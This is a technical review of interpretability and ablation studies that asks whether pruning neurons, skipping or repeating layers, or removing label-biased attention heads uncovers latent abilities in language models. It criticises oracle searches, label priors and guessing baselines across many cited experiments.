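Jain and colleagues explain this with a wrapper, a small added step that transforms the output of the old ability. Suppose a string contains 9 "a"s and 10 "b"s. If the old ability counts the "a"s, the simplest wrapper would add one to that count. The model would then correctly answer 10 when asked about "b", but it might also answer 10 when asked about "a". Deleting the wrapper would change both answers to 9, making the model right about "a" again but wrong about "b".

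The pruning experiment produced this pattern. To choose which neurons to delete, Jain and colleagues estimated how zeroing each one would change the loss on counting "a":

change in loss ≈ −(weight × gradient), summed over the neuron's weights

The researchers deleted the neurons whose removal was predicted to improve performance most. In models fine-tuned at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored good performance on "a", while accuracy on "b" fell. Choosing the neurons required correct answers for "a", so the selection added some information. But setting a few neurons to zero is very unlikely to create a counting procedure, so most of the procedure must have survived the fine-tuning.

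They also trained probes, which are simple linear models that estimate a quantity from a network's intermediate vectors. In most of the fine-tuned models, probes recovered the number of "a"s about as well as in the original model. The exceptions were models trained on few examples about "b" before being fine-tuned at the higher of the two learning rates.

Probes are weaker evidence than pruning, because they can find information that the network has never learned to use. In the pruning experiment, the model itself gave the correct counts. *Detection Without Suppression* reports that at one stage of Pythia-160M's training, probes detected repeated names with 99% accuracy, although the model scored only 41% on a task that depends on detecting them. But probes had already reached about 89% before training, when the network's weights were random.

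Retraining provided a third test. Most of the fine-tuned models counted "a" accurately again after 100 to 1,000 steps, whereas a comparison model that had originally learned to count "b" needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate to learn "a". However, models with little early practice on "b" took about 3,000 steps, two thirds as many as the comparison model needed. These are the models in which pruning had revealed the wrapper, so their retraining speed adds only a little to the evidence.

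Jain and colleagues repeated the retraining test on models with 91 million weights that write children's stories, after fine-tuning them not to write plot twists. Within 30 to 300 steps of retraining, the loss on stories with twists fell lower than it ever did in the comparison models. The generated stories are weaker evidence. After 30 steps, the share of stories with twists rose from 12% to 56% in one fine-tuned model, and from 12% to 31% in a model whose original training included no twists. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests samples of about 16 stories. The difference would then be 9 stories against 5, which could easily be chance. More generally, models trained to hide or forget an ability can sometimes regain it when their weights are disturbed.

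### How long a hidden ability survives

Whether fine-tuning hides or erases an ability may depend on how long the fine-tuning lasts. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained transformers on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The other half's share of the models' output soon fell from about 50% to nearly zero. But when the omitted rules appeared earlier in a sequence, the models could still use them to predict the ending almost as well as possible. This ability lasted for orders of magnitude more training steps before it too declined.

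Luo and colleagues attribute the slow decline to random drift in the weights. The model stops producing the dropped rules after a time proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and loses the ability to interpret them after a time proportional to 1/η². Halving the learning rate doubles the first period and quadruples the second, so the hidden ability survives longer. This fits the finding that probes and pruning recovered letter counting most easily after fine-tuning at a low learning rate. Luo and colleagues saw a similar delay in a model trained on text in two languages and then fine-tuned on one.

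In some experiments the ability survives because of how the experimenters set up the training. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) trained a small transformer, in a second phase of training, to stop producing one type of token. The probability of that type fell to 0.3%, while probes still identified the type of sequence with an average accuracy of 97.6%. The second phase changed only the final output layer, and the probes read from an earlier layer, so this training could not have erased the information the probes found.

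The evidence from models with billions of weights is less direct. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) took fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-3-8B and restored the original values of the weights that had changed most. It concluded that many of the changes had not helped and some may have done harm. However, restoring a weight copies information from the original model, so performance could improve even if the fine-tuned model no longer contained the ability.

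Weakening an added component avoids most of this problem. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, adds a low-rank update to a weight matrix. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that this update can create strong singular directions unlike any in the original matrix. Scaling them down greatly reduced the loss on text like the original training data and barely affected the new task. This result is the closest match to the wrapper result in these larger models, although it involves weakening components rather than deleting them and measures general prediction rather than a known ability. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning* (2025) proposes a rule for pruning fine-tuning changes with the same aim.

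### Suppression by part of the prompt

A model can also have an ability that it uses with some prompts but not others. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, trained a transformer with 25.7 million weights to predict how setting one variable, X, to a chosen value affects another, Y. The prompt mixes passive observations with records from experiments that set X. In the test cases, which Xun calls worlds, raising X raises Y. But a hidden common cause makes X and Y move in opposite directions in the observations, so a model that copies the observed trend predicts the wrong direction.

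With both observations and experimental records in the prompt, the model predicted the right direction in 18 of 50 worlds and the wrong direction in 19. In the other 13, its predictions hardly changed with X. When Xun erased the observations from the prompt, the model was right in seven of nine worlds. In a larger comparison, Xun kept the format of the observations but replaced their values with zeros, and correct predictions rose from 16 to 25 out of 33. The model could evidently learn from the experimental records, but the observations often kept it from doing so.

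The problem also appeared in a version with 0.93 billion weights, which predicted the wrong direction in 14 of 44 worlds when the prompts mixed both kinds of record. A model of the same size, trained and run only on experimental records, predicted the wrong direction in 3 of 50 worlds.

The next month, in *Located but Not Releasable*, Xun (2026) tested whether an intervention inside the smaller model could release the ability. Xun preregistered the test, fixing the criteria for success before collecting the data. Xun ran each prompt twice, once with the real observations and once with zeros in their place, then copied the intermediate vectors at the observations' positions from the second run into the first. The intervention removed no component and changed no weights.

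For each world, Xun measured the slope of the model's predictions, which is how much the predicted Y rises when X rises by one. The score is

share restored = (slope after copying − slope with observations) / (slope with zeros − slope with observations)

For example, if the slope is −0.20 with the observations, 0.40 with zeros and 0.33 after copying, copying restores 0.53/0.60 of the change in slope, or about 0.88. At the best site, layers 2 and 3, the average share restored was 0.889 across the 48 worlds that met the criteria, out of 608 that Xun screened. This does not mean that the intervention succeeded in 88.9% of worlds.

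The copying itself partly explains a high score. After it, the later layers receive nearly the same vectors as if the prompt had contained zeros, so the intervention is largely the same change to the prompt, applied partway through the model. A high score still shows that the later layers can produce the better prediction when they no longer receive the real observations.

In the earlier paper, Xun also looked for a small group of heads and feed-forward blocks responsible for the suppression. Copying the outputs of the eight most promising components restored only 0.20 of the change, which was not clearly better than copying those of random groups. So even when a model is known to suppress an ability, there may be no small part that researchers could delete to uncover it.

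The preregistered test also included a detector to decide when the model needed the intervention. On held-out prompts that did not need the intervention, the detector fired in 6.9% to 7.3% of cases, above the 2% limit Xun had set. It never fired in the 2,400 cases that needed the intervention. Xun's calibration on 40 worlds had not revealed the problem.

Xun then dropped the detector and added a vector to the residual stream on every prompt, to push the model towards its behaviour with zeros. In the 27 test worlds where raising X lowers Y, the number of predictions in the wrong direction fell only slightly, from 25 to 21. Xun concludes that no vector added at this site can expose the ability. But Xun tried only two strengths, and the model had trained only on worlds in which raising X raises Y. According to the earlier paper, even a model trained on experimental records alone predicted the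 wrong direction in 24 of 27 worlds with negative effects. The model may never have learned to recognise such effects, in which case it lacked the ability that the vector was meant to expose.

### From known cases to ordinary models

The addition and counting models show that deleting the right components can uncover a latent capability. But the experimenters could choose those components because they already knew what they were looking for. They took the key frequencies from the finished addition model, and they chose which neurons to prune using tests of an ability that the counting model had learned before fine-tuning. These results therefore do not show that uncovering a latent capability explains why ordinary models improve after losing attention heads.

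## Skipping layers separately for each question

Most of the experiments so far chose one removal and applied it to every question in a task. Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, searched for a separate sequence of layers for each question. For more than 60% of the questions that the intact models got wrong, they found a sequence that produced the correct answer. But they used the correct answer to each question to choose the sequence for that question. This kind of search, called an oracle search, can reach a high score even with a model that has no relevant ability.

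### How the search works

Because layers only add to the residual stream, a model still runs when a layer is missing. It can also run a layer twice by feeding the layer its own output. Li and colleagues call the resulting sequence a chain of layers, or CoLa.

Skipping a layer is a form of ablation, but repeating one adds a computation that the intact model never carries out. A correct answer that depends on a repeated layer therefore does not show that some component was suppressing that answer.

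The search starts from the normal order of layers and edits it. One edit skips a block of one to four layers, or repeats such a block up to four times. The search then runs the edited model on the question and gives a reward of 1 if the output matches the correct answer. It keeps the sequences it has tried in a tree, and next explores the one with the highest value of

Q/v + c√(ln V / v) − λ · (length / N)

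Here Q is the total reward from a sequence and its later edits, v is the number of times the search has visited the sequence, V is the number of attempts so far, N is the number of layers in the intact model, and c and λ are constants. The first term favours sequences that led to correct answers, the second favours those the search has rarely tried, and the third favours short ones. This method, Monte Carlo tree search, is best known from programs that play board games.

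Until the search finds its first correct answer, Q is zero for every sequence, so the answer key can't guide the choice of what to try next. Until then, the search simply favors short and untested sequences. It makes 200 attempts per question.

### Results with skips alone

Li and colleagues also ran the search allowing only one kind of edit, which separates the effect of removing layers from that of repeating them. They used 500 questions from each dataset. ARC-Easy contains multiple-choice science questions, nearly all with four options, and DART-Math contains mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

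| Model | Questions | Intact | Skips only | Repeats only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B Base | ARC-Easy | 27.8 | 75.4 | 65.4 | 95.8 |
| Llama-3-3B Base | DART-Math, level 1 | 7.0 | 27.8 | 26.6 | 63.6 |
| Llama-3-3B Base | DART-Math, level 5 | 1.4 | 8.2 | 5.0 | 25.6 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | ARC-Easy | 76.0 | 92.8 | 89.2 | 95.8 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | DART-Math, level 1 | 10.0 | 44.2 | 30.0 | 84.2 |
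| Llama-3-8B Instruct | DART-Math, level 5 | 12.4 | 13.4 | 21.6 | 47.8 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B Base | ARC-Easy | 24.8 | 76.8 | 49.8 | 95.8 |

Skipping layers raised the smallest Llama model's accuracy on ARC-Easy from 27.8% to 75.4%, one of the largest reported gains from removing components. The layer sequences that corrected wrong answers tended to be short, and Li and colleagues conclude that these sequences leave out noisy or misleading layers. However, the search penalises length, so it would favour short sequences even if the omitted layers did no harm.

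The ARC-Easy scores in the last column are suspicious because, with both kinds of edit, all six models scored exactly 95.8%, or 479 questions out of 500, although the intact models ranged from 24.8% to 76.0%. If the search were drawing on what each model knew, the better models should have scored higher. More likely, the search found the right answer to every question for which the marking program would accept one, whichever model it used. The other 21 questions may have had some fault, such as options with unusual labels.

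### What guessing would score

Suppose someone guesses at random on a question with four options, and we count the question as solved if any of k guesses is right. Each guess misses with probability 3/4, so

probability of success = 1 − (3/4)^k

The chance of at least one correct answer is 25% with one random guess, 76% with five and 94% with ten. With 200 guesses, the chance that all are wrong is about 1 in 10²⁵. Skipping layers reached 75.4%, about the same as five random guesses, although the search had 200 attempts. Even 95.8% corresponds to only 11 guesses.

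An oracle search can score highly even if the 200 sequences are not independent guesses. If one sequence always answers "A", another always "B", and two more always "C" and "D", a search over these four will solve every question, although none of their answers depends on what the question asks. In practice, many of the 200 sequences must give the same answer, and some produce nonsense, which is presumably why skipping alone stayed well below 100%.

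Picking one of 200 sequences for each question can convey up to 7.6 bits, and the answer to a question with four options is only two bits, so the choice of sequence can contain the whole answer. In earlier sections, the experimenters picked one set of heads or one matrix for thousands of questions, so the choice could not contain all the answers.

A direct control would be to run the search with a wrong option marked as correct. If it finds a sequence for the wrong option as often as for the right one, the gain is not evidence about the model's knowledge.

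Štefánik, Kadlčík and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs*, gave a DeepSeek model with seven billion weights puzzles from ARC-AGI, which is unrelated to ARC-Easy. Each puzzle shows two or three examples of a rule that transforms a coloured grid, and the model has to pick the result for a new grid from four options. An oracle search found a correcting sequence for 82 of the 181 puzzles that the intact model had failed. They then used a different check, putting the options in three new orders and requiring the right choice each time. Only 38 of the 181 puzzles still had a correcting sequence.

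So more than half of the apparent corrections disappeared, but the rest were not simply lucky guesses at a letter. Of the individual sequences the search had accepted, 119 of 333 passed the test, compared with 7 of the 524 it had rejected. Random guessing would pass 1 time in 64. Some of the sequences that passed may still have been right by luck, because a sequence that always leads the model to pick a certain kind of grid will give the same answer whatever order the grids are in. The best rule of this kind that Štefánik and colleagues tried was right 22% of the time.

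They also compared an oracle with guessing on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. They used the intact pretrained version of OLMo-3, a model with seven billion weights, and ten edited versions of it. The intact model was right on 53.3% of the questions, and at least one of the eleven versions was right on 86.6%. To estimate the effect of luck, they kept each version's accuracy but shuffled which questions it got right within each subject. At least one version was then right on 98.6% of the questions, so the eleven versions together covered fewer questions than unrelated models of the same accuracy would have.

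When Štefánik and colleagues drew a second set of answers and counted only edited versions of the model that were right both times, the score fell from 86.6% to 76.8%. They interpret the remaining advantage over the intact model as real potential. Their test rules out luck in drawing the answers. But an edited model that always gives the same arbitrary answer will be right twice whenever that answer happens to be correct, and the oracle will then select it.

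The low starting scores in the CoLa experiments evidently depend a great deal on the prompt and the marking. *Dr.LLM* (Heakl, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) reports 73.5% on ARC for the intact instruction-tuned Llama model with three billion weights, but what appears to be the same model scored 39.8% on ARC-Easy and 37.4% on the harder ARC-Challenge in the CoLa experiments. The base model with eight billion weights did better in the CoLa experiments (45.6% and 42.6%) than in *Dr.LLM* (22.5%). A different prompt might therefore have avoided some of the errors that the search corrected.

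### Free-form mathematics

On DART-Math the model has to write the answer itself, so the formula for four options does not apply, and a random number would almost never be right. Skipping layers raised the smallest Llama model's accuracy from 7.0% to 27.8% at the easiest level. This gain is harder to dismiss as guessing than the same model's gain on ARC-Easy.

But answers to mathematics problems are unevenly distributed, and small whole numbers come up often. Suppose that 30% of a test's answers are among the 20 most common answers in a training set. Someone who tries those 20 answers on every problem will solve 30% of the test without reading any of the problems.

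Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024), in *Keep Guessing?*, studied this problem for repeated sampling, in which a model answers the same question many times and gets credit if any attempt is right. They suspected that part of the improvement from extra attempts came from such common answers. A baseline that lists answers by how often they occur in the training set beat repeated sampling for some language models. On MATH, a widely used set of competition problems, *Keep Guessing?* reports that informed lists of answers did as well as repeated sampling or better, with far fewer attempts.

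*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) makes a similar point about pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k attempts is right. With enough attempts, this share approaches 100% as long as the model has some chance of producing each right answer, so it reflects luck as well as ability, especially when the answers are numbers from a small range. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k results for the same reason.

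An oracle search on mathematics therefore needs two baselines. The first is a list of common answers, with one entry for each different answer the search produced. The second is 200 ordinary samples from the intact model, which solve a problem if any of them matches the same answer key. If skipping layers solves clearly more problems than both baselines, the skipped layers probably matter. The CoLa results include neither comparison.

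### Choosing the layers without the answer

The obvious test is to choose the layers before seeing the answer. The same three researchers did this in a second, similarly titled paper, *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026). They now call a sequence of layers a program and their method PoLAR, for program of layers.

They first repeated the oracle search with four models. The results for Llama-3.2-3B Instruct on DART-Math were as follows.

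| Level | Intact | Skips only | Repeats only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 37.9 | 45.7 | 54.9 | 84.7 |
| 2 | 28.1 | 34.8 | 46.8 | 72.3 |
| 3 | 23.2 | 29.7 | 38.0 | 65.2 |
| 4 | 22.8 | 28.2 | 35.2 | 57.0 |
| 5 | 27.1 | 31.7 | 39.0 | 59.1 |

On average, the search gained 39.8 points with both skips and repeats, 15.0 with repeats alone, and 6.2 with skips alone. Repeating did better than skipping for all four models at all five levels, whereas in the first paper skipping had often done better.

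Li and colleagues then trained a small network of about 2.1 million weights to predict a program from the text of a question. The network divides the layers into blocks of at most four and marks each block to be skipped, kept or run twice. They trained it on the programs that the oracle search had found for the training questions. For each test question, it produced five ranked programs without access to the answer.

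The next table compares its first choice with a single answer from the intact model, and all five programs with five ordinary samples from that model. In the last two columns, a question counts as solved if any of the five attempts is right. Each level had 500 test questions.

| Level | Intact, one answer | PoLAR, first program | Intact, five samples | PoLAR, five programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
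| 1 | 42.4 | 46.2 | 47.6 | 68.4 |
| 2 | 28.6 | 30.2 | 43.2 | 48.0 |
| 3 | 27.2 | 28.2 | 32.8 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 27.6 | 28.8 | 32.8 | 40.4 |
| 5 | 28.6 | 30.2 | 35.6 | 45.8 |
| Average | 30.9 | 32.7 | 38.4 | 49.7 |

Without the answer key, the average gain shrinks from 39.8 points to 1.8, about a twentieth of its former size. That is a net gain of 46 questions out of 2,500. By the test used earlier for attention heads, it would be significant only if the programs switched fewer than about 22% of the answers between right and wrong. Li and colleagues do not report how many switched. The gain is positive at every level, which suggests that it is more than noise.

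Another version of the paper gives different figures for the easiest level. Accuracy rises from 37.7% to 85.0% with the oracle search, and from 51.1% to 54.6% with the predictor's first choice. The last two percentages fit a test of about 141 questions, on which right answers would have risen from 72 to 77. A net gain of five is statistically significant only if almost no other answers changed.

In both versions, the intact model scores higher in the predictor's test than in the oracle search, probably because the questions differ. The predictor's test used only questions held out from its training, while the search must have included the training questions, since it supplied the training programs. The paper does not explain why the held-out questions were easier. Each gain should therefore be measured from its own baseline, not by subtracting the search's 37.7% from the predictor's 54.6%.

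### Five programs against five samples

PoLAR's advantage looks much larger with five attempts, at 49.7% against 38.4% on average (51.2% against 43.8% in the other version). This comparison is fairer than the original search because both sides get the same number of attempts. But as with SPRINT, picking out the right attempt requires the answer key, and the scoring favors varied answers. Five different programs are less likely to repeat the same answer than five samples from the intact model, which often do.

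In the same experiment, MindSkip, an existing method that skips attention blocks to save computation, reduced Llama's accuracy at the easiest level to 6.8%. With five attempts, accuracy rose to 35.2%. Five independent attempts, each with a 6.8% chance of being correct, would include a correct answer about 30% of the time. Four more varied attempts can therefore add 28 points even when a model is nearly always wrong, so PoLAR's gain of 22 points at this level is not evidence of better mathematics. A fairer test would score only the most common of the five answers.

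### Gains in other experiments

PoLAR's first program helped some models much more than Llama. It raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy at the easiest level from 17.7% to 46.1%, a gain far too large to be noise. But the models were instructed to give only the final answer, in a strict format, and could write at most 50 tokens. If the intact Qwen often started to write out its working, it would have run out of tokens before answering, and a program that stopped this would have raised its score without improving its mathematics.

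The predictor also transferred to new tests. After training only on DART-Math, it raised Llama's accuracy on two sets of arithmetic word problems from 78.4% to 81.4% and from 71.5% to 73.7%. Its gains on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of multiple-choice exam questions, were much larger, for example from 19.0% to 39.0% in physics. These larger gains deserve less trust, because MindSkip raised the physics score even further, to 47.7%, while reducing accuracy on the first set of word problems from 78.4% to 9.0%. A model that had lost simple arithmetic is unlikely to have become better at physics. The intact model probably scored low on MMLU-Pro partly because of its answer format or a preference for certain answer labels, and almost any change to the layers reduced that problem.

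Štefánik and colleagues trained their own PoLAR predictors and tested them on MMLU. Predictors trained on mathematics lowered accuracy from 24.2% to 23.1% for the DeepSeek model and from 49.7% to 38.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Predictors trained on 490 MMLU questions mostly left the layers unchanged, and average accuracy across seven models stayed at 66.0%. Štefánik and colleagues used much less training data than Li and colleagues, so their findings are only weak evidence against the original result, but they do not support a general gain.

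In *Dr.LLM*, a small network at each layer controls whether the model skips that layer, runs it once or runs it twice as the model runs. Heakl and colleagues report gains of 0 to 2.5 points on ARC and 1.4 to 4.0 on DART-Math across six models. On eight other tests, accuracy fell by 0.85 points on average. Li and colleagues trained the same kind of network for Llama-3.2-3B, and the model scored slightly lower with it than without it at every level of DART-Math.

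Another large gain without the answer key comes from ARC-AGI. Štefánik and colleagues chose a program for each puzzle by testing how well it predicted the puzzle's two or three solved examples. On 177 new puzzles, the DeepSeek model's accuracy rose from 27.1% to 42.9%. The programs corrected 34 wrong answers and made 6 right answers wrong, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. With the same method, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 69.9%. Repeating layers 15 to 18 on every puzzle gave the DeepSeek model 44.6%, so it did not need a separate choice for each one.

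### Most of the useful programs repeat layers

That last program removes no layers, and few of the successful programs only skip layers. Of the 56 corrections on ARC-AGI that Štefánik and colleagues verified with reordered options, 25 only repeated layers, 31 combined repeats with skips, and none only skipped layers. For the first 100 GSM8K word problems, their oracle search found 634 edited programs that gave the right answer. Of these, 505 combined skips and repeats, 123 only repeated layers, and 6 only skipped them. The search proposed skips nearly as often as repeats, so it does not explain this imbalance.

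Repeating layers is not a reliable improvement either, because only certain blocks help, and only on certain problems. Repeating a block of up to four layers once lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 30.0% to 25.8%, on average across all possible blocks, and four extra passes lowered it to 7.0%.

PoLAR's small gains come from programs that may both skip and repeat layers, and the paper does not separate the effects of the two for the predictor. Skipping may contribute something, since skips were about three times as common as repeats in *Dr.LLM*'s training data, though many only saved computation on questions the intact model already got right. But Li and colleagues also tested three methods that only skip parts of the model and choose those parts without using the correct answer. All three lowered the accuracy of the first answer for every model at every level of DART-Math. For Llama at the easiest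 level, it fell from 42.4% to between 3.2% and 9.0%. These methods were designed to save computation, so one designed to raise accuracy might do better. So far, apart from MindSkip's doubtful scores on MMLU-Pro, skipping layers separately for each question has produced large gains only when the search uses the correct answer.

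## Removals that change which answer label the model prefers

In the PoLAR experiments, skipping attention blocks nearly destroyed a Llama model's arithmetic but more than doubled its score on multiple-choice physics questions. If a model has a strong label prior, meaning it favours one label such as "A" whatever the question, a removal that weakens this preference can raise the score without making the model better at the subject. Errors in the answer key can also raise the score after a removal, because a damaged model may start to give wrong answers that the key counts as right.

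### A constant added to every score

Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and the correct answer to half of them is "yes". A question's score is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", and the model answers "yes" if the score is above zero. The scores run evenly from 1 to 6 on the "no" questions and from 4 to 9 on the "yes" questions, so the model answers "yes" every time and gets 50%. Deleting a component that adds 5 to every score would shift these ranges to -4 to 1 and -1 to 4, and the model would get 80%.

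| | "No" questions | "Yes" questions | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 1 to 6 | 4 to 9 | 50% | 0.92 |
| Without the component | −4 to 1 | −1 to 4 | 80% | 0.92 |

AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of "yes" questions that score above a threshold against the share of "no" questions that do, for every threshold. It equals the probability that a random "yes" question scores higher than a random "no" question. Here a pair can be in the wrong order only if both scores lie in the overlap between 4 and 6. That happens in 2/5 × 2/5 = 16% of pairs, and half of those are in the wrong order, so the AUC is 0.92. Deleting the component lowers every score by 5, which leaves the order and the AUC unchanged.

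This case fits the definition of a latent capability, because the intact model's scores separated the questions well even though its answers contained no information about them. But anyone who could see the logits could have found the capability without the deletion, since moving the threshold from 0 to 5 gives the same 100 answers. The component interfered only with the rule that turned scores into answers, not with the model's ability to tell the questions apart.

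A component that adds a different amount to each question's score can make the scores worse at separating "yes" questions from "no" questions. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the "yes" questions average 2 points higher, the AUC is again 0.92. A component that adds random noise with the same standard deviation lowers it to 0.84. Deleting that component would restore the AUC to 0.92, but changing the threshold would not.

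Mean ablation helps to tell the two cases apart, because it would remove the noise but keep the constant 5. If zeroing a component raises accuracy and mean ablation does not, the gain may come from a label prior or from the zeros themselves.

### Searching for components that favour a label

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *UniBias*, looked for components that behave almost like the constant in the example. A feed-forward block outputs a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the text, so the text changes how strongly a vector affects the label logits but not which labels it favours. They removed vectors that, on a sample of prompts, had a large effect on the label logits, favoured some labels over others, and had nearly the same coefficient on every prompt.

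For the last condition, they divided the standard deviation of the coefficient by its mean. Coefficients of 9, 10 and 11 on three prompts are nearly constant and give 0.08, while 1, 10 and 19 give 0.73. Their printed formula for the second condition adds up deviations from the mean, which always gives zero, so the code presumably does something else. They applied similar conditions to attention heads. They used 20 labelled examples per class to choose the cut-off values, picking those that left the average label logits most balanced rather than those that gave the highest accuracy.

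Output calibration, the natural comparison, changes the decision rule without removing anything from the model. Contextual calibration, for example, replaces the question with an empty input such as "N/A", records the probability the model gives each label, and divides the model's later probabilities by these values. This is equivalent to subtracting a constant from each label's logit. Zhou and colleagues compared removal with three calibration methods on 12 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They used prompts with one example per class and averaged accuracy over five choices of examples.

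| | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | Llama 2, 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 67.07 | 72.54 |
| Contextual calibration | 68.49 | 73.06 |
| Domain-context calibration | 68.70 | 72.08 |
| Prototypical calibration | 66.81 | 72.56 |
| Removal | 70.46 | 75.51 |

Removal beat the best calibration method by 1.76 points in the smaller model and 2.45 in the larger one. However, the best calibration method varied by task. Using the best of the three for each task would give the smaller model an average of 70.1%, almost as high as with removal. Choosing methods after seeing the results overstates calibration's performance, but the comparison suggests that changing the decision rule could achieve most of the gain.

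WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, comes closest to the worked example. The smaller model scored 50.00% on it and varied by only 0.16 points between choices of examples, as expected from a model that nearly always gives the same label. Removal raised the result to 53.71%, but prototypical calibration of the intact model raised it to 57.11%. The intact model's label scores therefore contained more information about the answer than removal recovered.

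Some label priors depend on the prompt. On film reviews, Zhou and colleagues found a head in layer 16 that attended mostly to the last example in the prompt and favoured that example's label, even when they reversed the order of the examples. Another head in the same layer usually attended more to the example whose label was correct for the new review, and its attention alone would have classified 35 of 40 reviews correctly. Even the best of the model's 1,024 heads would almost never score that high by chance, so the information needed for the right answer was available in the model alongside the bias.

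This may explain why removal also made the model less sensitive to the choice of examples. On the film reviews, accuracy rose from 87.22% to 94.54%, and its standard deviation across choices of examples fell from 6.03 points to 0.62. Removing a single set of frequently flagged heads raised the average score on six tasks from 70.84% to 73.98%, and every task improved. These heads seem to contribute to a general preference among labels rather than interfere with any one skill.

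### GPT-2's preference for option A

In *Anchored Answers*, Li and Gao (2024) studied a more extreme label prior. They gave GPT-2 models multiple-choice questions from five datasets, using only those whose correct answer was not A. GPT-2 Large (774 million weights) answered A on 97.6% to 100% of the questions in each dataset. It also answered A on 99% of questions made of random characters, so the preference cannot depend on the content of the question.

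Li and Gao traced much of the preference to a few vectors in late feed-forward blocks. In GPT-2 Medium, one of these vectors most strongly promotes words such as "a", "an", "another" and "something". Part of the preference for option A therefore seems to be a preference for the ordinary word "a". LASER's cuts suppress similarly generic words in GPT-J.

Their correction goes beyond removal, however. They edited a vector v as follows:

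v′ = v − u(A) + λ · u(B/C/D/E)

Here u(A) is the vector that the unembedding uses to score the letter A, and the last term pushes the output towards another letter. λ ranged from 2 to 8, while the subtraction stayed the same. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-2 Small (124 million weights) on 446 science questions that it had originally answered with A.

| λ | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
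| Accuracy (%) | 1.3 | 16.8 | 63.9 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

Accuracy was 1.3% at the lowest setting, and it should have been much higher if removing the preference for A had uncovered knowledge of science. Instead, accuracy depended almost entirely on what the edit added. Li and Gao use the notation B/C/D/E elsewhere for the correct letter, so the edit most likely pushed the model towards the correct letter for each question.

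A fixed edit could hardly have produced these scores. With λ at 8, GPT-2 Small also answered all 114 logic questions correctly. Half of those answers are B and half are C, so a push towards one letter would have produced only about half of them. A push towards all the other letters equally would have worked only if GPT-2 Small already knew the answers, and the unedited GPT-2 models averaged only 23% to 47% across the datasets with one worked example in the prompt. In the published version, Li and Gao (2025) state that they did not use the answer key on the held-out tenth of the questions, but they do not explain what then determined which letter the edit favoured.

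The choice of questions exaggerates the gain too. The test includes only questions that the intact models answered with A and whose correct answer is a different letter, so the intact models score 0% and the edit cannot lower the score. Even choosing at random among the other three letters would raise the score on four-option questions from 0% to 33%. The experiment is good evidence about where the preference for A comes from, but it is not good evidence that the models knew the answers.

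### The same questions with different labels

If removing a component uncovers knowledge, the gain in accuracy should persist when the answer labels change. In *Option Symbol Matters*, Yang, Jian and Li (2025) replaced the letters A to D with the Roman numerals i to iv and left the questions and options unchanged. Llama 2 7B's accuracy on MMLU fell from 36.52% to 25.51%, which is about chance. The same change lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on a reading test from 80.36% to 54.46%.

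To find the heads responsible, they changed the labels in a prompt, inserted one head's output from the changed prompt into the original run, and measured the effect on the correct label's logit. The heads with the largest effects attended mainly to the labels and little to the text of the options. Yang and colleagues then intervened on 32 heads in Llama 2. These are the model's accuracies on MMLU.

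| | Letters A to D | Numerals i to iv |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 36.52 | 25.51 |
| Heads zeroed | 34.51 | 32.54 |
| Heads replaced by their averages | 33.54 | 27.87 |
| Heads' deviations from average amplified | 38.11 | 35.85 |

Removing the heads raised the score by seven points when the answer options were labelled with numerals, but lowered it by two points when they were labelled with letters. The intact model could already use much of the knowledge behind the seven-point gain when the options had letters, so the heads were interfering with answering by numeral. An experimenter who used only numerals would report that the removal had uncovered that knowledge.

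With numerals, replacing the heads' outputs with their averages produced only a third of the gain from zeroing them. This would be expected if much of the harm came from a constant push towards certain labels. On the reading tests, using the averages preserved between two fifths and two thirds of the gain, so a constant push cannot explain all of the harm.

The last row of the table is the strongest evidence against calling these heads harmful. The method in that row keeps the heads and amplifies the part of their output that differs from question to question, and it beat removal with both kinds of label. The heads must have carried useful information about the answers, which was lost when they were removed.

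### When guessing beats the intact model

A removal can also raise a score by making the model guess. Let S be the intact model's score on a test with k options per question. If a removal turns a random share d of the answers into guesses, the new score is

(1 − d)S + d/k

This is closer to chance, 1/k, than S was, so this kind of damage lowers scores that are above chance and raises scores that are below it.

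This could explain a strange result for hybrid language models, which combine attention with a mechanism that carries a running summary of the text. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) switched off all components of one type at a time. The summary mechanism is a state-space path in Falcon-H1-0.5B and linear attention in Qwen3.5-0.8B. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

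| | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, intact | 56.8 | 73.6 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 22.3 |
| State-space paths off | 22.4 | 21.1 | 26.5 | 3.0 | 26.3 |
| Attention off | 22.8 | 21.4 | 36.9 | 0.0 | 22.7 |
| Qwen, intact | 48.9 | 74.2 | 51.6 | 35.0 | 28.5 |
| Linear attention off | 25.0 | 26.1 | 26.8 | 0.0 | 23.0 |
| Attention off | 21.4 | 22.7 | 34.1 | 0.0 | 26.7 |

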